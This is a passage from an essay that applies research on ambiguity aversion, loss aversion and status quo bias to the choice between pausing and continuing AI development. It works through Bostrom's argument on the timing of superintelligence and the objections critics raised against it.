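Dimmock and colleagues explained the results with a set of priors. Suppose a person's best estimate of an event's probability is π, but she isn't fully confident in it. Let δ be her lack of confidence, from 0 to 1. Her set of priors then runs from (1 − δ)π to (1 − δ)π + δ. She combines the two ends as in Hurwicz's rule, with a weight α on the worse one. For a bet that wins if the event happens, the known chance she finds equally attractive is

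m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ.

For the average American, the researchers estimated α at 0.56 and δ at 0.40. With one winning colour in ten, the set of priors runs from 6% to 46%, and the formula gives 23.6%, compared with an average answer of 24.1%. With nine winning colours, the set runs from 54% to 94%, and the formula gives 71.6%, compared with an average answer of 71.0%. The person is slightly pessimistic in both cases, but a 10% estimate leaves much more room for the truth to be higher than lower, and the reverse is true of a 90% estimate.

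For a loss, the worse end of the range is the higher probability, so the formula becomes m = (1 − δ)π + αδ, which exceeds π whenever α does. A person with an α of 0.5 would therefore prefer known odds for any loss she thinks less likely than not, and vague odds for any loss she thinks more likely than not.

### Unlikely and likely catastrophes

The adviser from the earlier example shows what this might mean for AI. Suppose her best estimate of *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is 0.20 and the pause is again worth a sure 70. Continuing is worth 80 at that estimate, so she would recommend it. But with a δ of 0.40 and an α of 0.5, she treats *p* as 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.32. Continuing is then worth 68, so she recommends the pause.

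A second adviser has the same attitude to ambiguity but puts *p* at 0.80. He doubts that a pause would hold, so he values it at only a sure 25. At his best estimate, continuing is worth 20, and he would recommend the pause. But because the odds are vague, he treats *p* as 0.68, which raises the value of continuing to 32, so he recommends continuing. The unknown odds make the first adviser more cautious, but they give the second some hope that things are less bad than he thinks.

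There are several reasons to doubt this inference from small gambles. Nobody in these experiments could lose more than €20, and the American respondents' losses were hypothetical. The δ in the example comes from bets on gains. The formula also fits poorly with Kocher and colleagues' results for unlikely losses. It predicts that people would treat a vague one-in-ten chance of loss like a known 26% chance, but the median participant in their study treated it like a 9% chance.

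The formula is even less trustworthy for very small probabilities. For the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, it gives about 20%, which few people would accept as describing how they think. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* reports that several studies confirmed a preference for unknown odds for unlikely gains, those with a likelihood between 10% and 30%. One of these studies also found that unlikely ambiguous events became less attractive once people had experience of them. People cannot gain such experience with AI catastrophe, so their reactions will depend more on how others describe the danger.

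### Different people, different reactions

Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) surveyed almost 2,200 people in the Netherlands up to six times over three years. Respondents chose between a lottery with known odds and a €20 prize that depended on the Dutch stock market, for example on whether an investment of €1,000 would be worth more than €1,100 six months later. On average, they avoided unknown odds for likely events and sought them for unlikely ones, as in the American study.

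The researchers sorted respondents into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One type came close to choosing by a single probability estimate. Two types responded little to likelihood; one disliked ambiguity and the other slightly preferred it. The fourth type chose so erratically that the researchers could not say much about its attitude. These attitudes were stable over time and helped predict what people did with their own money. The ambiguity-averse type took the least investment risk, even after the researchers allowed for wealth and risk aversion.

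One round also asked about climate change, which resembles AI risk more than drawing chips from a bag does. Once the researchers corrected for measurement error, people's ambiguity aversion carried over fully from the stock market to the climate. Their likelihood insensitivity carried over less well, perhaps because people trust their own judgement more in some subjects than in others. If the same is true of AI, people who avoid unknown odds elsewhere would probably avoid them with AI too, but vagueness could distort their estimates by a different amount. However, climate scientists have long records and tested models, which forecasters of superintelligence lack.

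### Competence, comparison and conflicting experts

People sometimes prefer unknown odds to known ones when they feel knowledgeable about a subject. In *Preference and Belief* (1991), the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky let people bet either on their own judgement or on a lottery with the same chance of winning. People tended to prefer their own judgement in subjects they felt they understood, and the lottery in subjects they did not.

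AI researchers may therefore mind vague odds less than lay people do when the question is about AI. But knowing how to build a model is different from knowing what superintelligence would do, and the researchers whose median estimate doubled with a change of wording may have had little reason for confidence. The effect also depends on the option. A researcher who understands AI but knows little about treaties may find a pause vaguer than continuing. A diplomat may find continuing vaguer, and a lay person may feel ignorant about both.

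People may avoid unknown odds for a good reason. In most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, whoever filled the urn knows what is in it, and it is sensible to be wary of betting against someone better informed. When Chen removed this imbalance in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* but left the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. In experiments by Kocher and colleagues, the experimenters did not know the mix either, yet participants still showed some aversion for even-chance gains, so the imbalance probably does not explain everything. A similar imbalance exists in AI, where companies know more about their unreleased systems than the public does. A lay person who distrusts reassuring estimates may therefore be reacting to that imbalance rather than to ambiguity.

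Reactions also depend on whether people can compare the unknown odds with known ones. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Tversky asked some people to price both a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and others to price only one. People who priced both valued the bet with unknown odds less, but the difference seemed to disappear between the groups that priced only one. Golman, Loewenstein and Gurney, in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (2018), attribute ambiguity aversion to the discomfort of thinking about missing information. That would fit Fox and Tversky's result, because seeing known odds draws attention to what is missing from the other bet.

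People may therefore be less troubled by the unknown odds of continued development when they consider it on its own than when they compare it with a definite alternative, such as a six-month halt. If the alternative is an untested international agreement with no end date, the pause may look like the vaguer option. AI researchers probably notice the missing information even without a comparison, since many of them work on it, so the wording of the question may affect them less.

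The last condition is whether experts disagree with each other or share the same imprecise estimate. The adviser's two experts gave precise but conflicting figures for *p*, 0.02 and 0.40. If both had instead said that *p* was somewhere between those figures, the answers from the maxmin rule and Hurwicz's rule would not change, because the lowest and highest estimates would be the same. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred experts who were vague but agreed over experts who were precise but disagreed, even when the information was equivalent, and that they considered the disagreeing experts less credible. Baillon et al. (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, likewise found that people process conflicting beliefs differently from shared imprecise ones.

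The public mostly hears experts disagree about AI, since forecasters and researchers publish very different figures. Lay people may dislike this disagreement more than they would dislike a wide range that experts agreed on. If so, continued development would become less attractive to them when the disagreement they hear is about catastrophe, and a pause would become less attractive when they mainly hear experts disagree about whether it would work. They might also stop trusting the experts altogether and rely on their own impressions. AI researchers are often parties to the dispute, and a researcher who is confident in her own estimate may think the other side is wrong, so the disagreement would not make the odds feel vaguer to her.

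## What counts as the status quo when AI keeps advancing?

People often react to unknown odds differently when they could lose something than when they could gain something, and what counts as a loss depends on the starting point. In most decisions the starting point is clear, because the existing arrangement lasts until somebody changes it. But AI systems keep improving, so a person who wants to leave things as they are could mean several things. She could want to keep today's systems or the life people would have without advanced AI, and a pause would preserve both. She could also want to keep the present rate of progress or avoid new rules, in which case continued development is the status quo.

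### Four baselines

Today's level of AI is the baseline people can observe. They know roughly how current systems affect their jobs and their children's homework, so they can say what they would be giving up without a forecast. Relative to this baseline, superintelligence is an offer that people can decline while keeping what they have. A pause would only partly preserve the baseline, though. Companies would stop building more capable systems, but they and criminals would keep finding uses for existing ones, so daily life could look quite different after ten years with the same models.

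If the status quo is the present rate of progress, continued development preserves it, and people who have planned around that rate lose something if progress stops. This baseline fits Bewley's idea that a person's plans are her status quo. A manufacturer that has built a factory to supply chips for next year's models would lose much of its investment, and a patient who hopes AI will help find a treatment in time might lose her best chance.

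The present rate of AI progress is hard to define. If a measure of AI capability rose by 10 points two years ago and by 20 points last year, keeping the rate means another 20 points this year, while keeping the trend means 30 or 40. A law that held progress to 20 points would preserve the status quo for someone who counts in points per year, but would be a slowdown for someone who expected the acceleration to continue. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI raises this problem, since he believes that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

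Continuing is also the status quo if the baseline is no new rules. Each company decides for itself whether to train its next model, but a general pause needs a law, a treaty or an agreement among rivals. The best argument for this baseline is that people may usually do whatever the law does not forbid, so anyone who wants a prohibition has to make the case for it. A prohibition may also be badly designed or hard to repeal. But legislators do not apply this presumption to everything. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement want a similar test for AI. Once a halt was in force, the presumption would favour keeping it, because lifting it would be the new act.

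Two people on the forum LessWrong argued about this baseline in early 2026 without quite naming it. One held that a government that forcibly blocks medical advances harms patients, just as a gunman would if he kept a surgeon from operating. The other replied that nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists have not yet made. On this view, the disease harms the sick, and a regulator who slows research only fails to help them. The two could agree about how many people would die during a pause and still disagree about whether the pause had harmed anyone, because they had different ideas of what patients already have.

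The remaining baseline is the life each person can expect if nobody builds advanced AI. Unlike today's level of AI, this baseline gets worse over time, because people age and die. The best argument for it is that it describes what would actually happen to a person. She cannot keep her present health, so comparing superintelligence with that would be misleading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's detailed argument from this baseline leads him to accept far more risk than most people would expect.

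### How the baseline can reverse a choice

The adviser from the earlier example can show how much the baseline matters. The pause is again worth a sure 70, and continuing is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. To leave ambiguity out, suppose she knows that the chance of catastrophe is 0.21. The values now measure how good each outcome is before she compares it with a baseline, so that her dislike of losses isn't counted twice. Let λ (lambda) be the weight she gives a loss relative to a gain of the same size. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion.

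Suppose she counts from 70, the value of the pause. Pausing changes nothing and scores 0. Continuing brings a gain of 30 with a chance of 0.79 and a loss of 70 with a chance of 0.21, so it scores

0.79 × 30 − λ × 0.21 × 70 = 23.7 − 14.7λ.

The score is negative once λ exceeds about 1.6, and she then recommends the pause.

Now suppose she measures gains and losses from 100, because she has come to expect that AI will go well. The pause is a sure loss of 30 and scores −30λ. Continuing has a 0.21 chance of losing 100 and scores −21λ. She recommends continuing whatever λ is, because no outcome is a gain any more and a larger λ worsens both scores in the same proportion.

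A baseline of 100 is optimistic about AI, since the adviser knows there is a 21% chance of catastrophe. If she instead uses 79, the average value of continuing, she recommends the pause only if λ is above about 2.2. Above a baseline of about 89, no degree of loss aversion is enough for her to recommend it. The required λ also rises as the baseline falls below 70. For someone whose present situation is worth only 50, even the pause would be an improvement, and λ must exceed about 1.9. Loss aversion therefore favors the pause most when the baseline equals the value of the pause, 70.

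The baseline changes the adviser's recommendation only for some estimates of the danger. Without loss aversion, she would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 30%. If λ is 2, she would accept up to about 18% with a baseline of 70 and up to 30% with a baseline of 100. With either baseline, she would recommend continuing if she put the chance at 5% and pausing if she put it at 40%.

### How much more do losses weigh?

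For someone who counts from 70, the answer depends on whether λ is above 1.6, and researchers disagree about that. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea of loss aversion, estimated λ at 2.25 in 1992. In the largest review since then, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. They consider it 95% likely that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102, which is entirely above 1.6.

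*Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, compares that figure with two lower ones. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a mean of 1.31 in 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and got only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of the same size, in no particular order. The table applies these estimates to the adviser's choice.

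| Estimate of λ | Continuing, counted from 70 (pause scores 0) | Continuing against pausing, counted from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | −5.0: pause | −41.1 against −58.7: continue |
| 1.31 (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart) | 4.4: continue | −27.5 against −39.3: continue |
| 1.07 (Yechiam and Zeif) | 8.0: continue | −22.5 against −32.1: continue |

Part of the disagreement is about how researchers design the bets. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) found loss aversion when they repeated another team's experiments with the original tasks. They then removed the features that set losses apart from gains (unequal sizes, losses listed in increasing order, and status quo effects), and loss aversion for small amounts disappeared in five studies with 2,001 participants. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue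 of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Some of what earlier researchers measured as loss aversion may have been reluctance to leave the status quo, since a person who turns down a bet also keeps things as they are. Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) also questioned whether loss aversion is a stable trait, because recent studies have reported that it can vanish or even reverse when the surrounding choices change.

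These findings do not transfer easily to AI. Zeif and Yechiam's result concerns small sums, so people may still weigh large losses more heavily than equal gains, and researchers cannot run experiments with real stakes as large as the end of civilisation. If the weight on losses, λ, does vary with context, a person's λ for AI might also differ from their λ for money.

The adviser's calculation also simplifies by treating a loss of 70 as exactly seven times as bad as a loss of 10. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and found that people generally become less sensitive as amounts grow, so each further point lost hurts a little less. People also respond too weakly to differences in likelihood, as they do when the odds are vague. Using the curve for amounts that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992,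 the adviser who counts from 70 needs a λ of about 1.8 before she recommends the pause. If she also follows their curves for probabilities, she treats the 21% chance of a loss as about 26% and the 79% chance of a gain as about 60%. The threshold then drops to about 1.1, so even the estimate of 1.31 would favour the pause. The adviser who counts from 100 still recommends continuing under both adjustments.

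### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the baseline for decisions about developing superintelligence "is not safe". Bostrom rejects several writers' comparison of this development to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down goes home safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation could kill her at once, but without it she faces a small daily risk of death that grows over time and eventually kills her. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

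Bostrom also devised the reversal test for status quo bias, with the philosopher Toby Ord, so it is no surprise that he questions the assumption that leaving things alone is safe. His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is a little over 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when

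(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97.1%.

The arithmetic is correct. The limit changes little if people have 50 years left instead of 40, falling to 96.4%, but it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. According to tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if success gave people only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if all 60 years were also twice as good. Loss aversion makes a large difference only in this more modest case. With 40 years as the reference point and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, a person would accept a risk of up to 94.6% for the chance of 1,400 years, but only about 20% for the chance of 60.

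All of this assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says so, and leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. The choice of view matters greatly when the danger is extinction, because the person-affecting view counts only the remaining years that living people would lose, while the impersonal view also counts the loss of all the generations that would have followed.

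### How long to wait, and when to pause

A patient may put off an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and Bostrom's next model allows humanity to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a price, because people go on dying. In the simplest version, the best time to launch comes when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*).

Here *m₀* is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1 in 40, *m₁* is the yearly risk afterwards, 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger of launching. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, the formula says the best time to launch is when that danger has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then cut it by roughly two percentage points, which is about the same as the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have gone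 well. If safety work removes half of the remaining danger each year, waiting reduces it faster, and the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 3%.

The recommended delay changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. The table shows this delay for starting risks of 20% and 50% when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and for a starting risk of 50% when safety work achieves nothing. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

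| Assumptions | Starting risk 20%, some progress | Starting risk 50%, some progress | Starting risk 50%, no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count, all equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | Never launch |
| Life after success is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | Launch now |

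If the risk is 50% and research cannot reduce it, Bostrom's model gives either "launch now" or "never", depending on how much a person cares about the distant future and how good she thinks it would be. These are questions about values, which better forecasts of AI would not settle.

The baseline also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait, so self-interest alone should make them want an earlier launch. In the simple model with 10% yearly progress, someone with about ten years left should accept a launch once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young would hurry for their grandparents'.

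Bostrom argues that researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems, so safety work will probably advance fastest once they can study the full system. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, perhaps a year of fairly fast progress after that, and then a slowdown. On this view, a pause of a few months to a few years just before full deployment improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to speed up development in the years before the pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles the "surgical" pause from the 2023 debate, except that Bostrom would ideally stop after the dangerous system exists and before it runs at scale. His proposal is also closer to delayed deployment than to what most campaigners mean by an AI pause.

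Who pauses also matters. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He concedes that no developer is clearly ahead at present and that any lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, or push the work into military programmes if it exempted national security. An international ban might close that loophole, but it could become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else. He thinks it might be workable for the United States and China to halt large training runs together for a short time, with inspectors checking compliance.

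Many of Bostrom's warnings concern how one pause affects the next. If governments pause too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse when a pause would help. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, they lose credibility. A pause could also be extended repeatedly, because those in charge may think "not today" on the planned launch day and again at every later date. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

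### Objections to Bostrom's baseline

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who has long written about AI risk, thinks that disclaimer lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then deny having recommended it. His main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay in technological progress could be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction.

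The objection has force even for someone who cares only slightly about the future. One LessWrong reader adapted Bostrom's simple timing model to people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the selfish optimum is to launch after about eight months, at a risk of 19%. Someone willing to make the sacrifice could wait almost eleven years, until the risk was about 6%.

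Others think that future people should not carry so much weight. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the idea that risks to human existence have a special moral importance that ordinary risks lack. Similarly, a LessWrong reader who welcomed Bostrom's paper argued that the billions of people alive now count for almost nothing in a calculation that includes everyone who might ever live. An intermediate view, which gives future people some weight but not in proportion to their possible number, could accept a delay of years without accepting one of centuries.

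Häggström also objects that Bostrom substitutes life expectancy for what living people want. He writes that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He reports no survey, so this is a guess, though probably a good one. A refusal could come from loss aversion or attachment to an ordinary lifespan, but it could also come from a considered wish to see one's children grow up in a world one understands. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weak on this point, because a surgeon normally operates only on a patient who has agreed, and that patient's decision does not commit other patients to surgery.

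Several LessWrong readers argued that the conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumptions that the only goal is to lengthen the lives of people now alive, and that only superintelligence can lengthen them much. One reader tested the model with a case that a footnote of Bostrom's allows, in which the risk figure stands for the share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would pass Bostrom's simplest test, since the average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something they care about, such as how the years are shared. Readers also pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly managed superintelligence might leave people alive under permanent oppression. They added that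 it assumes everyone gets the longer life, although the powerful might keep it for themselves.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall position. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He added that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. Critics answered that caring more about the living is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

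Bostrom's baseline assumes that without superintelligence people will keep dying at about today's rate. The most direct objection is that researchers might learn to slow ageing by other means, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. This would hardly affect the choice between launching now and never launching. If people could expect another 200 years without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to about 86%. Slower ageing would matter much more for when to launch. With a life expectancy of 200 years and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch in the simple timing model is when the risk has fallen to about 4% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to more than fifteen years.

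Bostrom recognises the effect. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. The effect is smaller in his more elaborate model, partly because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early. One LessWrong reader complained that he models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far. He agreed that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

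## How strong is the pull of the status quo when the odds are unknown?

A person's baseline determines what she counts as a loss. It may also have a simpler effect, because people choose an option more often when they know it is the existing one. Researchers have measured this pull mostly for ordinary options and less often for those with unknown odds.

### The basic effect

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked 486 students to make a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, a national commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some students chose among four possible splits. Others read that the commission already used one of the four, and chose whether to keep it or switch.

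| Split (cars / highways) | Share choosing it when it was the existing split | Share choosing it when no split was the existing one | Share choosing it when another split was the existing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60 / 40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50 / 50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30 / 70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

People chose each split most often when it was the existing one. But the groups were small, and the difference for the equal split could easily be due to chance.

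Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up this decision and five others in a formula. If a share *n* of people would choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is the status quo. An option that half of people would choose rises to about 59% when it is the status quo. The pull matters most for options that few people would otherwise choose. One that 10% would choose rises to about 25%, while one that 90% would choose rises only to about 92%.

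Many AI policies are a matter of degree, such as how long a company must wait before using a new model to build the next one. So was another of the decisions, in which students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. Depending on the version, the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. The students gave it 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 on average, so raising the starting point by 200,000 raised their average by about 50,000. If legislators behaved the same way, a first waiting period of 14 days would lead to shorter later periods than a first period of 90 days, even with the same evidence.

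When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with the students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. The students received no money for their answers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought the pull would be stronger in real life, where people have habits and commitments and sometimes do not notice that they have a choice.

The finding has mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decisions with 311 and then 316 Americans, after publishing their plans. They estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. Three of the four decisions showed the bias again. It was strongest for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.5 times as high when it was the existing split as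 when another one was. At 2.5 times the odds, an option that 20% of people chose as an alternative would be chosen by about 38% as the status quo.

The bias failed to replicate in the decision about the colour of a car that the buyer had ordered but not yet received. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour costs almost nothing and that the buyer knows exactly what she will get. The bias was weaker for job offers than for the safety budget, and weaker still for investments, the only question that stated the odds (for example, a 50% chance that a stock would rise by 30%). This order is roughly what one would expect if the pull of the status quo grew with uncertainty. There was little or none where the outcome was certain, some where people knew the odds, and more for jobs and the safety budget, where the odds were unknown.

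But the four decisions also differ in other ways. A person could reasonably assume that a safety commission had reasons for its existing budget, but wouldn't assume this about the colour of a car. Keeping the budget on that assumption is not a bias.

### Keeping things as they are or doing nothing

Someone who keeps the status quo may prefer it or may just prefer not to act. Ritov and Baron (1992) separated these motives in *Status-quo and omission biases* by describing changes that would happen unless someone stopped them.

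In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to switching his shares to another company. He does not object, and he later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with his old shares. Henry gets the same question, objects and keeps his shares, then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with the new ones. Twenty students ranked how bad the people in five such stories would feel. Fourteen usually thought that the person who acted to keep things as they were would feel worse than the person who let the change happen, while only four usually thought the opposite.

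In another experiment, 50 students chose between pairs of options, such as two student loan schemes or two medical insurance policies. Each pair came in nine versions, which varied which option was the existing one and which option required the student to act. Ritov and Baron looked at the cases where a student's choice changed from one version to another:

- When the versions differed only in which option required action, 72% of the changes favoured doing nothing.
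- When the versions differed only in which option was the existing one, 51% of the changes favoured the existing option, which is about what coin tosses would give.

In the versions where both options required an action, 62% of the changes favoured the existing one. The status quo therefore seems to have some pull of its own, but a weaker one than inaction.

A third experiment set the two motives against each other. Twenty-five students first chose between two options, then read that one was in place and that the other would replace it unless they objected. When students had preferred the option now in place, they let it be replaced 27% of the time, and when they had preferred the replacement, they objected only 10% of the time.

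The difference between these motives matters for AI because AI keeps changing unless someone acts. For people who see today's AI as the status quo, attachment to it favours a pause, but reluctance to act favours letting development continue. If people react to AI as Ritov and Baron's students did to loans and insurance, the reluctance would usually be stronger. Some people who would rather keep AI as it is would then not support the steps needed to do so.

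Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias both favour continued development for someone whose baseline is the present rate of progress or the absence of new rules. If an open-ended halt were already in force, both would favour keeping it.

However, it is not always clear who is acting. An engineer acts by training the next model, while a legislator who wants development to continue can let it continue by doing nothing. A citizen who votes makes the same effort either way. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier work in which people preferred action when the decision maker was responsible for those affected. Many people see governments as having that responsibility.

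Reluctance to act may also depend on the outcome people expect. In a later article, *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that people always judged acting more harshly than failing to act when both led to the worse outcome, but this difference shrank or reversed for the better outcome. A government might therefore receive more blame for a pause that went wrong than for equal harm from allowing development to continue, but it could receive at least as much credit for a pause that went well as for an equally good result from allowing development to continue.

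### The label alone

Calling a policy the status quo may also make people like it more, as Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) found in *Loss aversion and status quo label bias*. They explain the effect by loss aversion. Suppose policies A and B each have one advantage worth 10 points and no disadvantages, and people give losses double weight. Someone who thinks of A as the status quo sees a switch to B as losing A's advantage, which counts as 20, and gaining B's, which counts as 10, so she keeps A. If she had thought of B as the status quo, she would have kept B for the same reason.

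The label has the opposite effect on disadvantages. Removing an existing disadvantage is only a gain, while taking on a new one is a loss, so the disadvantages of the policy already in place count for less. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel measured how averse people were to such losses, and they could use this in their model to predict how much the label would help a policy.

With AI, a speaker can truthfully call either option the status quo. "A pause would preserve the AI we have now" and "continued development would leave present policy in place" are both correct, because they use different baselines. The effect that Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel describe would make a pause look better in the first sentence and continued development look better in the second, although neither sentence contains any information about what would happen next.

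The size of this effect is uncertain. In Ritov and Baron's third experiment, students also adjusted one option until it was as attractive as another. Telling them that one option was the status quo made almost no difference to their answers. With only 25 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and adjusting a number is a different task from judging a policy. Loss aversion is also not fully independent evidence for the explanation, because *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* links it to certain features of experiments, including describing the safe option as the status quo.

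### Owning a gamble with unknown odds

None of these experiments compared known odds with unknown ones. In Ellsberg's experiment, someone who dislikes unknown odds would normally choose the urn with known odds. But if she already held a ticket for the other urn, status quo bias would favour keeping it and ambiguity aversion would favour exchanging it. *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (Roca, Hogarth and Maule, 2006) reports three experiments that tested which effect is stronger.

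In the first experiment, students were more likely to choose the unknown urn when they already held a ticket for it. The experiment used Ellsberg's two urns, with 180 business students at the University of Leeds and an imaginary prize of £10. When students chose freely, 28 of 72 (39%) took the unknown urn. When they held a ticket for the unknown urn and could swap it for a ticket for the known urn, 24 of 41 (59%) kept it. In a third group, who also held the ticket but named their colour before hearing about the swap, 50 of 67 (75%) kept it.

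Students had to tick a box either to keep or to exchange the ticket, so reluctance to act cannot easily explain the result. Roca and colleagues think regret played a part. A student who has named red can easily imagine swapping her ticket and then watching a red ball come out of the urn she gave up.

The experiment had weaknesses, some of which its designers pointed out. The money was imaginary, and each group had its own session, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results. Students also could not say that they were indifferent, though in the experiments by Kocher and colleagues most people gave answers consistent with neutrality towards unknown odds. Someone who does not care which urn she draws from loses nothing by keeping her ticket, so keeping it is hardly a mistake.

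The other two experiments, with 78 and 86 students, used real money, although only ten randomly chosen students in a session received what their choices earned. The gambles used bags of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest yellow or blue. Students knew how many balls were yellow and how many were blue in one bag but not in the other. The last experiment presented the same gambles as investments in a stock that could rise, fall or stay the same. Some students received tickets for the unknown option, while others chose their own ticket from three such gambles.

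| Experiment | Free choice | Received the ticket | Chose the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, imaginary money (180 students) | 39% | 59% | not tested |
| Bags of balls, real money (78 students) | 43% | 52% | 71% |
| Investments, real money (86 students) | 35% | 47% | 59% |

The table shows the share of decisions in favour of the unknown option. With real money, the effect was statistically significant for students who had chosen their ticket. For students who were given one, the differences of 9 and 12 points could be due to chance, as those groups had only 16 and 17 students.

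In the two experiments with real money, each student also decided both with and without a ticket. Most decisions stayed the same. Of those that differed, between 73% and 91%, depending on the group, fitted status quo bias, meaning that the student kept the unknown option when they held it but chose the known one when they did not.

Choosing something may strengthen attachment to it, but the evidence is thin. The difference between students who chose their ticket and students who received one was marginal in one experiment and unclear in the other. If the effect is real and applies to AI, people who chose careers in AI development may be more attached to continuing it than people who only live with its results. Campaigners who helped win a halt might be similarly attached to the halt.

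Dislike of unknown odds may not be enough to make people leave an uncertain course they are already on. A person might prefer a well-defined pause to continued AI development if she were choosing from scratch, but still prefer to continue because development is already under way.

### When only one option is uncertain

Roca and colleagues always gave students a gamble with unknown odds and offered them one with known odds. In their working paper *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) tested all four combinations of known and unknown odds for the gamble students held and the one they were offered, with 143 students at New York University.

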